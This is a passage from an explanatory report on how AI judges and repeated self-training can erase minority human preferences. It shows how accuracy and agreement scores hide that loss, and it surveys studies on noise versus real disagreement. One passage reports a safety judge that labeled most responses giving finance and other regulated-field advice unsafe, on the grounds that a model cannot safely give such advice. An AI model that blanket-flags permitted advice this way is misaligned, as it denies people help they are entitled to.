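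The proof treats users as if they all shared the same scores and chose partly at random. The result can be very different if users have firm preferences that differ. Suppose 60% of users always pick a blunt answer if there is one, and 40% always pick a cautious answer if there is one. With very many candidates, both kinds are always available, so the picks split 60/40 in every round and the disagreement survives.

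The following calculations compare the two cases. Both start from a model that splits 50/50 and assume that each new model learns the shares of the picks exactly.

| Candidates shown | Wavering users, blunt share after 5 rounds | Wavering users, long run | Firm users, blunt share after 5 rounds | Firm users, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| 4 | 82% | 100% | 67% | 68% |
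| Very many | 88% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

With two candidates, firm and wavering users produce identical results, because a firm user often sees two answers of the same kind and has to pick one. With more candidates, diversity falls faster if users waver, but the loss stops short of collapse if they are firm. Letting people pick what the next model learns therefore does not always lead to collapse, but pairwise comparisons don't prevent it even when users are firm.

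Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. An image classifier, rather than people, scored the images, so the experiment is closer to AI judging than the paper's title suggests.

When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes, as expected. In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in its top-ranked class. This score was not designed to favor any class, but the class proportions still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. An AI judge could have the same effect if it was more confident about some viewpoints than others and developers kept only its most confident verdicts.

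Adding real photographs largely prevented this. When they made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly even, while the average score rose and then leveled off. The same approach would reduce the loss on the cancer question but not eliminate it. Suppose wavering users choose between two candidates, and the rest of the training data consists of human-written answers that split 60/40. The blunt share would settle near 62% if human answers made up two thirds of the data, 69% if one third, and 84% if one tenth.

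### When preferences or other models also change

So far the people in the loop have kept the same preferences, but people may come to like what they often see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed their users' opinions. In their version of the loop, people's preferences move part of the way toward the new model's average output after each round.

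They prove that training only on picked outputs can then make both the model and its users converge on a single output. Which output wins depends on the starting point. The proof covers only cases where the eventual winner starts with at least three quarters of the model's output and people's preferences are already close to it, so it doesn't show that every small early lead has this result.

A simple version of their model shows how this could affect the cancer question. Suppose people initially prefer the blunt answer 60% to 40%, and the AI initially gives each answer half the time. Each round, people choose from very many candidates, and their preferences move a fifth of the way toward the AI's average output. If the parameter for how decisively people choose is set to 1, the AI gives the blunt answer 94% of the time after five rounds, and people prefer it 73% to 27%. If their preferences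 stay fixed, the AI gives it 88% of the time.

The measured loss then depends on when researchers collect the human reference distribution. The model is 21 points away from the people of round five but 34 points away from the original annotators. Running a new survey every round would understate the loss, because some of the agreement would come from people adapting to the model. Researchers could avoid this by also surveying people who had not used the model.

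Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough outside data in every round, the model and its users reach the same stable mix from any starting point. The proof guarantees this only if picked outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data, and less than 1% when the decisiveness parameter is 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so stability may well hold with much more model output.

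Models also train on each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that do this while people with different preferences select some of the data for each. More human selection raises the average reward of an isolated model, but with two models it can lower the reward of either one.

In a numerical test of 100 rounds, Zhang and colleagues slightly increased the amount of human-selected data for the first model. This raised the first model's reward whether the two models influenced each other weakly or strongly. It also raised the second model's reward when the influence was weak but lowered it when the influence was strong.

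This test measured reward, not diversity, so it doesn't show that either model lost minority answers. But it weakens the assumption that more human data for one model must help the whole system. If an assistant and its judge learn from each other, developers would need to check both after adding human labels to either one.

### Contested preferences over several generations

The experiments in mathematics are good evidence that repeated training can concentrate a model's answers, but poor evidence about values, because losing a minority answer counts as a success whenever the majority is right. The CIFAR-10 experiment avoids that problem, since an airplane is no more correct than a dog, but its classes are not opinions held by groups of people. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues is closer to preference labeling, but its win rates over three generations do not measure whether divided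 verdicts became more one-sided.

A direct test could add one measurement to such a training loop. Before training, researchers would collect perhaps 200 contested pairs with 100 human labels each (20,000 in total) and keep them out of the training data. Each generation would then judge every pair many times, and the researchers would compare its split on each pair with the human split. Asking the annotators again would show how many held firm preferences.

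One pair would not be enough, because with 100 annotators the measured share on a 60/40 item has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the first-round loss in the sharpening example. Over 200 such pairs, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.35 points. Shifts in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average, so the researchers would also need to count how often the judge favored the human minority.

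The test would need at least two versions of the loop, one in which each new model labels the next round and one in which the first judge labels every round. Both would use the same prompts and amount of training. If the minority share fell equally in both, repeated training on the first judge's labels would be enough to explain the loss. If it fell faster when each new model became the judge, the difference would measure how much feedback between generations adds to the loss.

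## Why accuracy and agreement scores miss the loss

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often its labels match human ones. That score can rise from one generation to the next while minority judgments disappear, because it counts matches without recording which answers the judge no longer gives.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, each with two possible labels. Annotators are unanimous on 900 items and split 60/40 on the other 100. A *modal judge* always gives the label that most annotators chose for that item. A *matching judge* gives each label as often as annotators do, so on each divided item it has a 60% chance of giving the majority label and a 40% chance of giving the minority label.

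The modal judge scores 100% against majority-vote labels. The matching judge scores 96% because it gives the less common label on about 40 of the divided items.

The modal judge still scores higher when comparing each verdict with one randomly chosen annotator, a method that may seem fairer because dissenting votes also count. It matches the annotator on 900 + 60 items, or 96%. The matching judge does so on 900 + 52, or 95.2%, because two independent 60/40 draws agree only 52% of the time.

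The same thing happens with any majority. If a share p of annotators choose a label and the judge gives it with probability q, the chance of a match is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

When p is above one half, the score rises as q increases to 1, so any shift toward the majority improves it, even if the majority is 51%. The matching judge scores (1 − p)(2p − 1) lower than the modal judge on each divided item. The gap is 8 percentage points at 60/40 and reaches its maximum of 12.5 points at 75/25.

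Two annotators drawn at random also match 95.2% of the time on this test. So the modal judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other, which a developer could mistake for better-than-human judgment.

The problem gets worse if the reference labels come from the previous generation instead of people. In the earlier sharpening example, where each round multiplied the log-odds by 1.5, the first new model's sampled verdicts would match the original judge's 53% of the time. By the fifth round, the cautious answer's share would have fallen from 40% to 4%, but the model would match its predecessor 85% of the time because both would usually give the more common answer.

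### Majority-vote labels

Most tests of AI judges use a single "gold" label for each item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this the standard approach and lists 14 works that measure how often a judge's top answer matches the human one. The paper found that researchers seldom validate judges against the full distribution of human ratings.

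If 60 of 100 people vote "blunt" and 40 vote "cautious", and a developer records only "blunt", nobody can tell that label from a unanimous one. A judge that answers "cautious" is then marked wrong, even though 40 of the 100 people chose the same answer.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the benchmarks that developers use to choose judges. Some contain only chosen and rejected answers selected by majority rating, and others mostly test mathematics, reasoning and other tasks with a correct answer. The researchers tested five models on questions that divide people. The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions, but they took a side much more often when they judged two opposing arguments, even though the prompts allowed a tie. A conventional benchmark score would not have revealed this. But a judge that always answered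 "tie" would look perfectly neutral without recording how people split.

Better statistics can't restore votes that the gold labels leave out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a model's accuracy score for the mistakes of the judge that graded it. Their formula uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct responses it marks correct, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect responses it marks incorrect:

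corrected accuracy = (share marked correct + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marks 60% of responses correct, the corrected accuracy is 50%. This correction is useful when each response has a right verdict, and its stated assumption is that human disagreement is absent or already resolved. In the worked example, with both labels equally common, the modal judge would have perfect sensitivity and specificity. The matching judge would have 96% for each, and the formula would treat its 40 minority verdicts as errors to correct.

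Researchers raised the problem before language models were commonly used as judges, for example in *The Disagreement Deconvolution: Bringing Machine Learning Performance Metrics in Line with Reality* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Guerdan and colleagues cite this paper among studies that try to separate annotators' errors from meaningful disagreement.

That separation can change a score considerably. On the divided items, the modal judge matches 60% of individual votes whatever the reason for the split. If the annotators hold firm views, there is no noise to remove, and the judge still contradicts 40% of them. If they all waver but lean toward the same label, the judge matches everyone's usual answer.

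### Averages over mostly clear items

In the worked example, minority votes make up 4% of all human labels, so losing every one of them has little effect on an average score. Small improvements elsewhere can easily hide the loss.

Suppose a first-generation judge is right on 97% of the unanimous items and reproduces the 60/40 split on the divided items. It matches a random annotator 92.5% of the time (0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 52%). The second generation is right on 99% of the unanimous items but always gives the majority answer on the divided items, and it scores 95.1%. Of the 2.6-point gain, 1.8 points come from correcting mistakes and 0.8 from dropping the minority answer. A developer who saw only the total would probably count the whole gain as progress.

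Filtering the test set makes the average score more likely to miss the loss of minority judgments. If developers remove close calls because the labels look unreliable, the average covers even fewer of the items where those judgments could disappear.

### Dominant labels

One label can also dominate a whole dataset. In Pramanik and colleagues' study, people marked 46 of 500 Bengali comments as hateful, so a judge that never used that label would still match 90.8% of the human labels. The rare label would disappear here even if people agreed on every comment that deserved it.

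*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that a dominant label inflated agreement among safety judges. Six models answered yes/no questions about responses from GPT-4o mini, such as whether a response was safe or whether it refused the request. Three hundred prompts asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another 56 were about violence and other overt harms. The researchers also translated the material into five languages.

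These are the English results, with Krippendorff's alpha as the score corrected for chance:

| Prompts | Question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and decisions | Is the response safe? | 73.77% | −0.04 |
| Advice and decisions | Did the model refuse? | 99.77% | 0.40 |
| Violence and other overt harms | Is the response safe? | 91.95% | 0.60 |
| Violence and other overt harms | Did the model refuse? | 95.47% | 0.90 |

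When labeling the safety of advice, the judges agreed on almost three quarters of labels, which is no better than chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the raw agreement rate is an average over pairs of judges, chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, as happens when roughly 85% of all labels are the same.

One of the six judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a model cannot safely give such advice in regulated fields. A majority vote would probably have removed this dissent, and the raw agreement figure gives little sign of it.

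The refusal results show why raw agreement is hard to compare across datasets. Almost none of the responses to the advice prompts were refusals, so judges could agree 99.77% of the time by nearly always answering "no". Refusals were common on the overt harms, and the judges had to tell them apart from other responses. Raw agreement was lower there, but alpha was more than twice as high.

Alpha can also mislead in the other direction. When a label is very rare, a few mismatches can bring alpha close to zero even if the judges nearly always agree, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. Their study compares models only with other models and with themselves, so it can't show which human judgments the models missed.

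Correcting for chance does not remove the advantage of always giving the modal answer. If both labels are equally common in the worked example, two random annotations agree 50% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, but its value against a random annotator is still higher for the modal judge (0.92) than for the matching judge (0.904).

### When annotators must choose one answer

Even a complete record of votes can leave out part of what people think, because an annotator may consider two labels reasonable but have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy* and attribute it to missing context and vague criteria, such as an incomplete definition of "toxic". It differs from firm disagreement, in which each annotator accepts only one label.

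The researchers compare two ways to collect ratings. In a *forced-choice* design, each annotator selects one label. In a multi-label design, each annotator selects every label that could reasonably apply, and those labels form a *response set*.

Two quite different groups could produce the same 60/40 vote on the cancer question:

| | Accept only "blunt" | Accept only "cautious" | Accept either | Forced-choice vote | Find "cautious" reasonable |
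|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm group | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60/40 | 40% |
| Flexible group | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60/40 | 60% |

The table assumes that people who accept either label choose evenly between them. In the flexible group, "cautious" gets a minority of the votes, though most people find it reasonable. A judge that never chose "cautious" would drop an answer that the majority accepts.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task tells annotators what to do when more than one label fits. For example, the task can add a "Maybe" option and instruct annotators to use it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. Without such an instruction, even a judge that reproduces the 60/40 vote exactly could misrepresent how many people would accept each answer.

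The researchers tested the effect on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, using five AI judges. In an early version of the study, the data contained only forced choices. To stand in for the missing response sets, they varied β, the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They measured each judge's *consistency*, the share of comments on which the judge's ratings and the human ratings led to the same decision to allow or remove the comment.

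Claude 3.5 Sonnet always had the best forced-choice agreement, so standard validation would have selected it at every value of β:

| β | Consistency of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Consistency of Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.3, the judge chosen by standard validation scored 0.55, 34% worse than Mistral Small's 0.84. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report a largest gap of 31%.

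The early result depends heavily on β. When β was below 0.3, the standard choice was right. To argue that 0.3 was plausible, the researchers estimated β from the judge models' ratings. They got 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, but at most 0.11 for the other three. Because these estimates describe models, they don't show how many people would have accepted a second label.

We would also expect a rise like Mistral Small's, from 0.06 to 1.00, from a judge that led to the removal of nearly every comment. Raising β means that more comments count as toxic under the human ratings, until such a judge is right about all of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forced choices can change which judge looks best, but weak evidence that Mistral Small understood the comments better.

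### Better predictions, less variety

The scores developers use to track language models through repeated training can also hide a loss. In the preprint *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained successive generations of GPT-2 on text from earlier generations. Zhang recorded perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, and the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of texts.

The last column below is calculated from the perplexity. It would roughly equal the entropy if the model were well calibrated and both measurements used similar texts and natural-log units.

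| Round | Entropy | Perplexity | Natural log of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 3.91 |

Over three rounds, entropy fell 39%, from 3.48 to 2.12, while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 25.2. A developer who compared only the first and last perplexity scores would have concluded that the model had improved.

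A model's entropy normally falls somewhat as it learns to predict text better, so the fall alone does not prove harm. Comparing entropy with the log of perplexity, in the last column, gives stronger evidence. The two were nearly equal at the start, but by round three entropy was 1.1 lower. On those assumptions, the model had become much more certain than its predictions justified.

Zhang explains the mismatch by noting that perplexity depends mostly on common continuations. A model can keep predicting these well while losing rare ones, much as a judge can stay accurate on clear items while losing minority answers.

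The warning period was short, though. Perplexity was lowest in round two, slightly higher in round three and well above its starting value in round four. Zhang counts a collapse as visible only when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value, which did not happen until round seven. Most developers would have noticed a problem before then.

Another version of the experiment shows lasting loss more clearly. When a tenth of the training text was real, perplexity peaked at 34.0 in round three and fell to 29.7 by round ten, slightly better than at the start. But entropy was still 36% below its starting value, at 2.21.

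Noticing the problem late can also make it harder to repair. In a run on a collection of simple stories, Zhang tried to restore models from different rounds with a small amount of training on text that was 0.5% real. Perplexity came down to 57 for the round-four model, but only to 124 for the round-eight model. With 10% real text and four times as much training, both recovered to between 37 and 39.

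The experiment shows that a standard score can improve during repeated training while a model's predictions narrow, but AI judges may not follow the same course. It measured how a model predicts text rather than how it labels preferences, and its GPT-2 model had 124 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as the Llama 2 model in the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues.

### Measures that reveal the loss

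Four measures can show what an accuracy score leaves out:

- The *entropy gap* is the entropy of the human labels minus the entropy of the judge's labels. A positive gap means that the judge is less divided than people are.
- The *distance to the human distribution* is the total variation distance that Hu and colleagues used.
- *Minority recall* is the chance that the judge gives the minority label when a randomly chosen minority annotator's vote is the reference.
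- *Scores split by human agreement* report results separately for items on which people agree and items that divide them.

On the divided items in the worked example, the modal judge has an entropy gap of 0.97 bits, a distance of 0.4 and a minority recall of 0%. The matching judge has an entropy gap of zero, a distance of zero and a minority recall of 40%.

The right target for minority recall is the rate that another annotator from the same population would reach, which is 40% on a 60/40 item. A recall of 100% would not be better, because a judge could reach it by always giving the minority label, which would erase the majority's judgments instead.

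Scoring the unanimous and divided items separately makes the problem easier to see but does not solve it alone. Against a random annotator, the modal judge scores 96% overall, but 100% on the unanimous items and 60% on the divided ones. The matching judge scores only 52% on the divided items, so accuracy still favors the modal judge. The distance should also be calculated separately for the two groups, because the modal judge's average distance is only 0.04 over all 1,000 items but 0.4 on the divided ones.

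Two more judges show how entropy can mislead. A *reversed judge* splits the divided items 40/60 instead of 60/40. A *misplaced judge* always gives the modal answer on the divided items but splits its verdicts 60/40 on 100 items where people are unanimous, giving the unanimous label 60% of the time. The table gives averages over all 1,000 items, except for minority recall, which applies only to the divided ones:

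| Judge | Matches majority label | Matches random annotator | Entropy gap | Distance | Minority recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | 100% | 96% | 0.097 bits | 0.04 | 0% |
| Matching | 96% | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Reversed | 94% | 94.8% | 0 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Misplaced | 96% | 92% | 0 | 0.08 | 0% |

The last three judges have the same average entropy as people, but only one of them represents people's views. The misplaced judge also gets the same score as the matching judge against majority labels, even though it has lost every minority judgment and added doubt where there was none.

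Taking the absolute entropy gap for each item before averaging would reveal the misplaced judge, because the gaps could no longer cancel out. It would not reveal the reversed judge, since 60/40 and 40/60 have the same entropy. The distance detects both errors, but it doesn't show which answer the judge underuses, so minority recall is still useful for that.

### How many human labels are needed

All four measures depend on knowing how people split, and a few votes give a poor estimate. With five annotators on a 60/40 item, even a judge that matched the population exactly would appear 0.17 away from the human distribution on average. With 100 annotators, the figure is about 0.04. Small samples also make people look less divided. Five votes on such an item have an average entropy of 0.80 bits, compared with the true 0.97, so a judge's entropy gap looks smaller than it is.

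The number of votes also affects which items count as divided. Three annotators will be unanimous on a 60/40 item 28% of the time and split on a 90/10 item 27% of the time. A developer who sorted items by three votes would therefore put many in the wrong group.

Radharapu and colleagues generally counted a question as divided if no more than 70% of people chose the most common answer. One of their sources had 25 answers per question, and another had 100. With 25 answers, a question whose true split is 80/20 still has about an 11% chance of being counted as divided. Only four of their ten datasets recorded how people had answered, so the researchers chose the remaining questions by other criteria, such as whether a problem was unsolved or a norm varied by culture. Those questions can show whether a judge takes sides, but not how far its answers are from the human distribution.

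Collecting a few more ratings per item can help considerably. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement metric did.

Developers who have only one vote per item can still avoid the advantage that accuracy gives the modal judge, provided they record the judge's probabilities. They can score the squared difference between the probability and the vote, counting a vote for the label as 1 and a vote against it as 0. If a share p of people choose the label and the judge gives it a probability of q, the expected score is

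p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected score is lowest when q equals p. On a 60/40 item, it is 0.24 for the matching judge and 0.40 for the modal judge, so the judge that preserves the split now does better. Averaged over many items, scores based on single votes no longer favor a judge that leaves out the minority, although a single vote can't show how divided people are about any one item.

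## Noise removed or values lost

A drop in minority recall means that a judge has stopped giving some people's answer, but minority recall doesn't measure whether that answer was worth keeping. When 40 of 100 annotators disagree with the majority on the cancer question, a judge that always gives the majority label drops their answer. This corrects the data if the 40 misread the question, but if they hold a considered view about how to talk to patients, it deletes that view. There is good evidence for both interpretations, sometimes from the same dataset.

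### The case for denoising

Annotators get tired, skip sentences and click the wrong button. When their mistakes are independent, a vote removes most of them. If each annotator mislabels an item 20% of the time, a majority vote of five annotators is wrong only 6% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 only 0.4%. Leaving the mistakes in also weakens training. If they turn a unanimous preference into an 80/20 split, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score gap of only 1.39 between the two responses, although every annotator actually prefers the same one.

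Voting works much less well when annotators tend to make the same mistake, because extra votes then reinforce it. This happened in mathematics when models trained on their own majority answers that were wrong. An AI judge can still help if it doesn't tend to make the same mistake, and the best recent evidence for denoising comes from such cases.

In word-sense labeling, an annotator reads a sentence and picks a word's meaning from a list. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had two models, GPT-5.5 and the open Gemma 4 31B, separately relabel all 226,036 items in SemCor, a standard human-labeled training set. The models disagreed with the human label on 21.30% and 21.85% of items, both most often on verbs. The researchers then retrained three older classifiers, changing only the labels. With GPT-5.5's labels, accuracy on a separate test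 set rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points against the original human answers, and by 5.3 to 6.2 points against a corrected version.

The models' labels favored the most common meanings less than the human labels did, whereas simply sharpening the human labels would have favored them more. The share of items labeled with a word's first-listed sense, usually the most frequent one, fell from 73.7% to 68.1%, and the entropy of the senses recorded for each word rose by 0.06 bits. The retrained classifiers improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test items where the correct sense was not the first one, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the other items. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the human annotators had defaulted to the first sense too often.

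The test answers contained similar mistakes. Three professional lexicographers reviewed answers that a panel of models had disputed, and changed 211 of them. GPT-5.5 was wrong under the old answer key but right under the new one on 190 items, and the reverse was true on only five. Versions of GPT-5.5 had helped choose the items for review, which might have favored it. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after that selection, gained 177 items and lost 17.

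This is strong evidence that AI relabeling can bring back labels that people underused, but weaker evidence about minority judgments. The entropy that rose measures how a word's meanings are spread across many sentences. Each sentence still received a single label, so any disagreement about it was lost, as before. The experiment also ran for only one round, with a strong model labeling data for weaker ones.

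Some items also had no clear right answer. On the hardest ones, the lexicographers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.537. Some of the listed meanings are nearly identical, such as "place restrictions on" and "place limits on" for the verb "restrict". When the researchers merged similar meanings, the lexicographers agreed more often.

Another argument for denoising is that labels that several judges agree on make better training data. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, built a dataset of response pairs that differ only in subtle ways, then separated the preferences that judges shared from those of individual judges. Training on the shared preferences was significantly more data-efficient. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a method that keeps only examples that several evaluators agree on. Changing the evaluators or the rubric changed which examples passed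 but made little difference to the trained model. The paper supports this filter for general instructions and rejects the broader claim that less data is always better.

Both results fit the view that much of the disagreement among judges is noise, but they would also fit if clear cases taught a model most of what its test scores measure. Even before training begins, an agreement filter also shifts the labels on the divided items that pass it toward the majority answer. Suppose three judges each independently have a 60% chance of giving the blunt answer. They will all agree on 28% of such items, and 77% of those unanimous labels will be "blunt" (0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³)). This shift improves the labels if the minority answers were mistakes, but otherwise it exaggerates the majority view.

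### The case for lost values

The opposing argument starts from what people disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two preference datasets made mostly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators favored different responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers restored them.

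They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
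| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to the disagreement in only a minority of cases, and these were errors in the responses that some annotators missed or considered less serious. Treating all disagreement as random noise is clearly wrong for this data.

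However, disagreements that aren't noise don't always involve values. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and a person who wanted a shorter answer about gold and silver necklaces loses little if the model gives a longer one. The refusal categories come closest to conflicts of value, and they were common only in MultiPref. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to identify the causes, and they agreed with one another moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

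With a widely used judging prompt, an AI judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people had strong and opposite preferences, almost the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which they agreed. It picked a winner for only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators called a tie. So the judge could partly detect when two responses were similar in quality, but not when people were strongly divided over them. The three rates were closer together in HelpSteer2, at 57.3% for divided pairs, 64.6% for agreed ones and 51.9% for ties.

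People can ask for the same value but mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey that asked people in 75 countries to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular value, requested by 49%. Some of them wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. A judge told to choose the "more truthful" response has to favor one of these meanings. Respondents also disagreed about whether a model should seem human and how strict its guardrails should be, and many distinguished between what it should do by default and on request.

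Most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. This is weaker evidence of disagreement, because the answers averaged 40 words and people may want something without mentioning it. The respondents were also all English-speaking crowdworkers.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in Malaysia, tested what is lost by keeping only one response per prompt. It gave 20 participants prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses won majority support, so keeping only the top response would discard at least one that most raters accepted.

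The 79% figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses (65%). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The stricter count is also close to chance, since all three raters accepted more than one response on 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and they explained why. Dropping the second response removes a reasonable option from the data, but this is a milder loss than erasing the only answer a group accepts, because the data still includes the first response, which all three raters accepted.

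### Shared perceptions, different priorities

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, looked at why judges prefer different responses. They asked 21 AI judges to choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs, and also to compare them on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. (This figure excludes two judges that strongly favored one position. With them it was 83.6%.)

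In one comparison, 19 judges split 11–8 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. Yet all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found response A more insightful. They agreed on these qualities but apparently weighted them differently. In a small test with 21 cases chosen for disagreement, seven people agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time and on individual attributes 92.8% of the time.

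The researchers also estimated how much each attribute counted toward each judge's overall choices. These weights were almost the same when estimated from different halves of a judge's data, but they differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Random slips would not produce priorities that stable. Sets of reference labels also reflect different priorities. Longer responses tended to be preferred in one dataset but not in another, so a judge can't match both with the same priorities.

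Cao and colleagues counted an attribute comparison only when a judge gave the same definite answer in both presentation orders, which removes much of the noise in advance. Agreement was far lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which final answer was correct 66.0% of the time. In most of the disagreements on these two attributes, one of the judges must be wrong. The study therefore supports treating disputes about facts as noise to be removed, but it also supports the view that removing disputes about priorities loses real differences in values.

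For the cancer question, this suggests asking annotators about the qualities of each response as well as which one is better. If both camps agree that the blunt response is more informative and the cautious one gentler, the split is about which quality matters more. If they disagree about whether the survival figure is right, someone should check it.

### Telling error from disagreement

A sensible first step is to look at the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labeling tasks on a scale. The scale starts with content that anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement means someone miscounted. It then moves to patterns that guidelines can define but that leave some real ambiguity, such as what an image shows. It ends with judgments that draw on a person's own beliefs, such as whether a text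 is sexist. The cancer question belongs near that end, but its annotators can still make mistakes. Four tests can help separate the causes of a split.

**Ask the same person again.** Repetition shows how much of the disagreement comes from individuals who waver. If a person's two answers are independent,

share due to wavering = how often one person's two answers differ / how often two people's answers differ

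When annotators split 60/40 on an item, two chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. If an annotator who labels the item twice gives different answers 12% of the time, that inconsistency accounts for a quarter of the disagreement, and stable differences between people account for the rest.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) comes close to this test. Its 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate course, judged 720 pairs of responses, with two annotators per pair. Each annotator judged each of their pairs twice, once by choosing the better response and once by rating the responses separately. The two preferences matched only 60% of the time. Two different annotators matched 59% of the time when choosing and 54% when rating, so annotators agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other.

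The formula, applied directly, would attribute about 87% to 98% of the disagreement to wavering. That is too high because the format changed between the two rounds, which probably changed some answers. Many of the mismatches were also mild. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, people's two answers agreed 88% of the time. A better test would repeat the identical question after people have had time to forget their first answer.

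The study also found little overlap between the pairs that seemed to divide annotators most in one format and those that seemed to divide them most in the other. Some of that mismatch is chance, because each pair had only two annotators, but it still means developers can't reliably identify contested items from a single small round of votes.

Asking someone the same question again can't reveal a mistake they make every time, such as misunderstanding an instruction or holding a false belief about survival rates. It can also make flexibility look like carelessness, because someone who considers both responses acceptable may choose a different one each time.

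**Asking for a one-sentence reason** can expose a misreading. "It doesn't tell them to see a doctor" is a mistake if the response does, while "They asked a direct question and deserve a direct answer" is a view about what makes a good response. Comparisons on separate attributes, like those in *JudgeProfile*, are a more structured way to collect reasons.

People may invent a reason after choosing, however, and two people can use the same word differently, as respondents did with "truthful". Someone also has to interpret the explanations, and when two people coded a sample of the PRISM answers for values, their kappa was only 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also had a language model develop its own categories from the answers, but the categories, useful at first, became too broad or redundant as the model read more. Having an AI judge interpret the explanations could therefore lose distinctions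 they were supposed to preserve.

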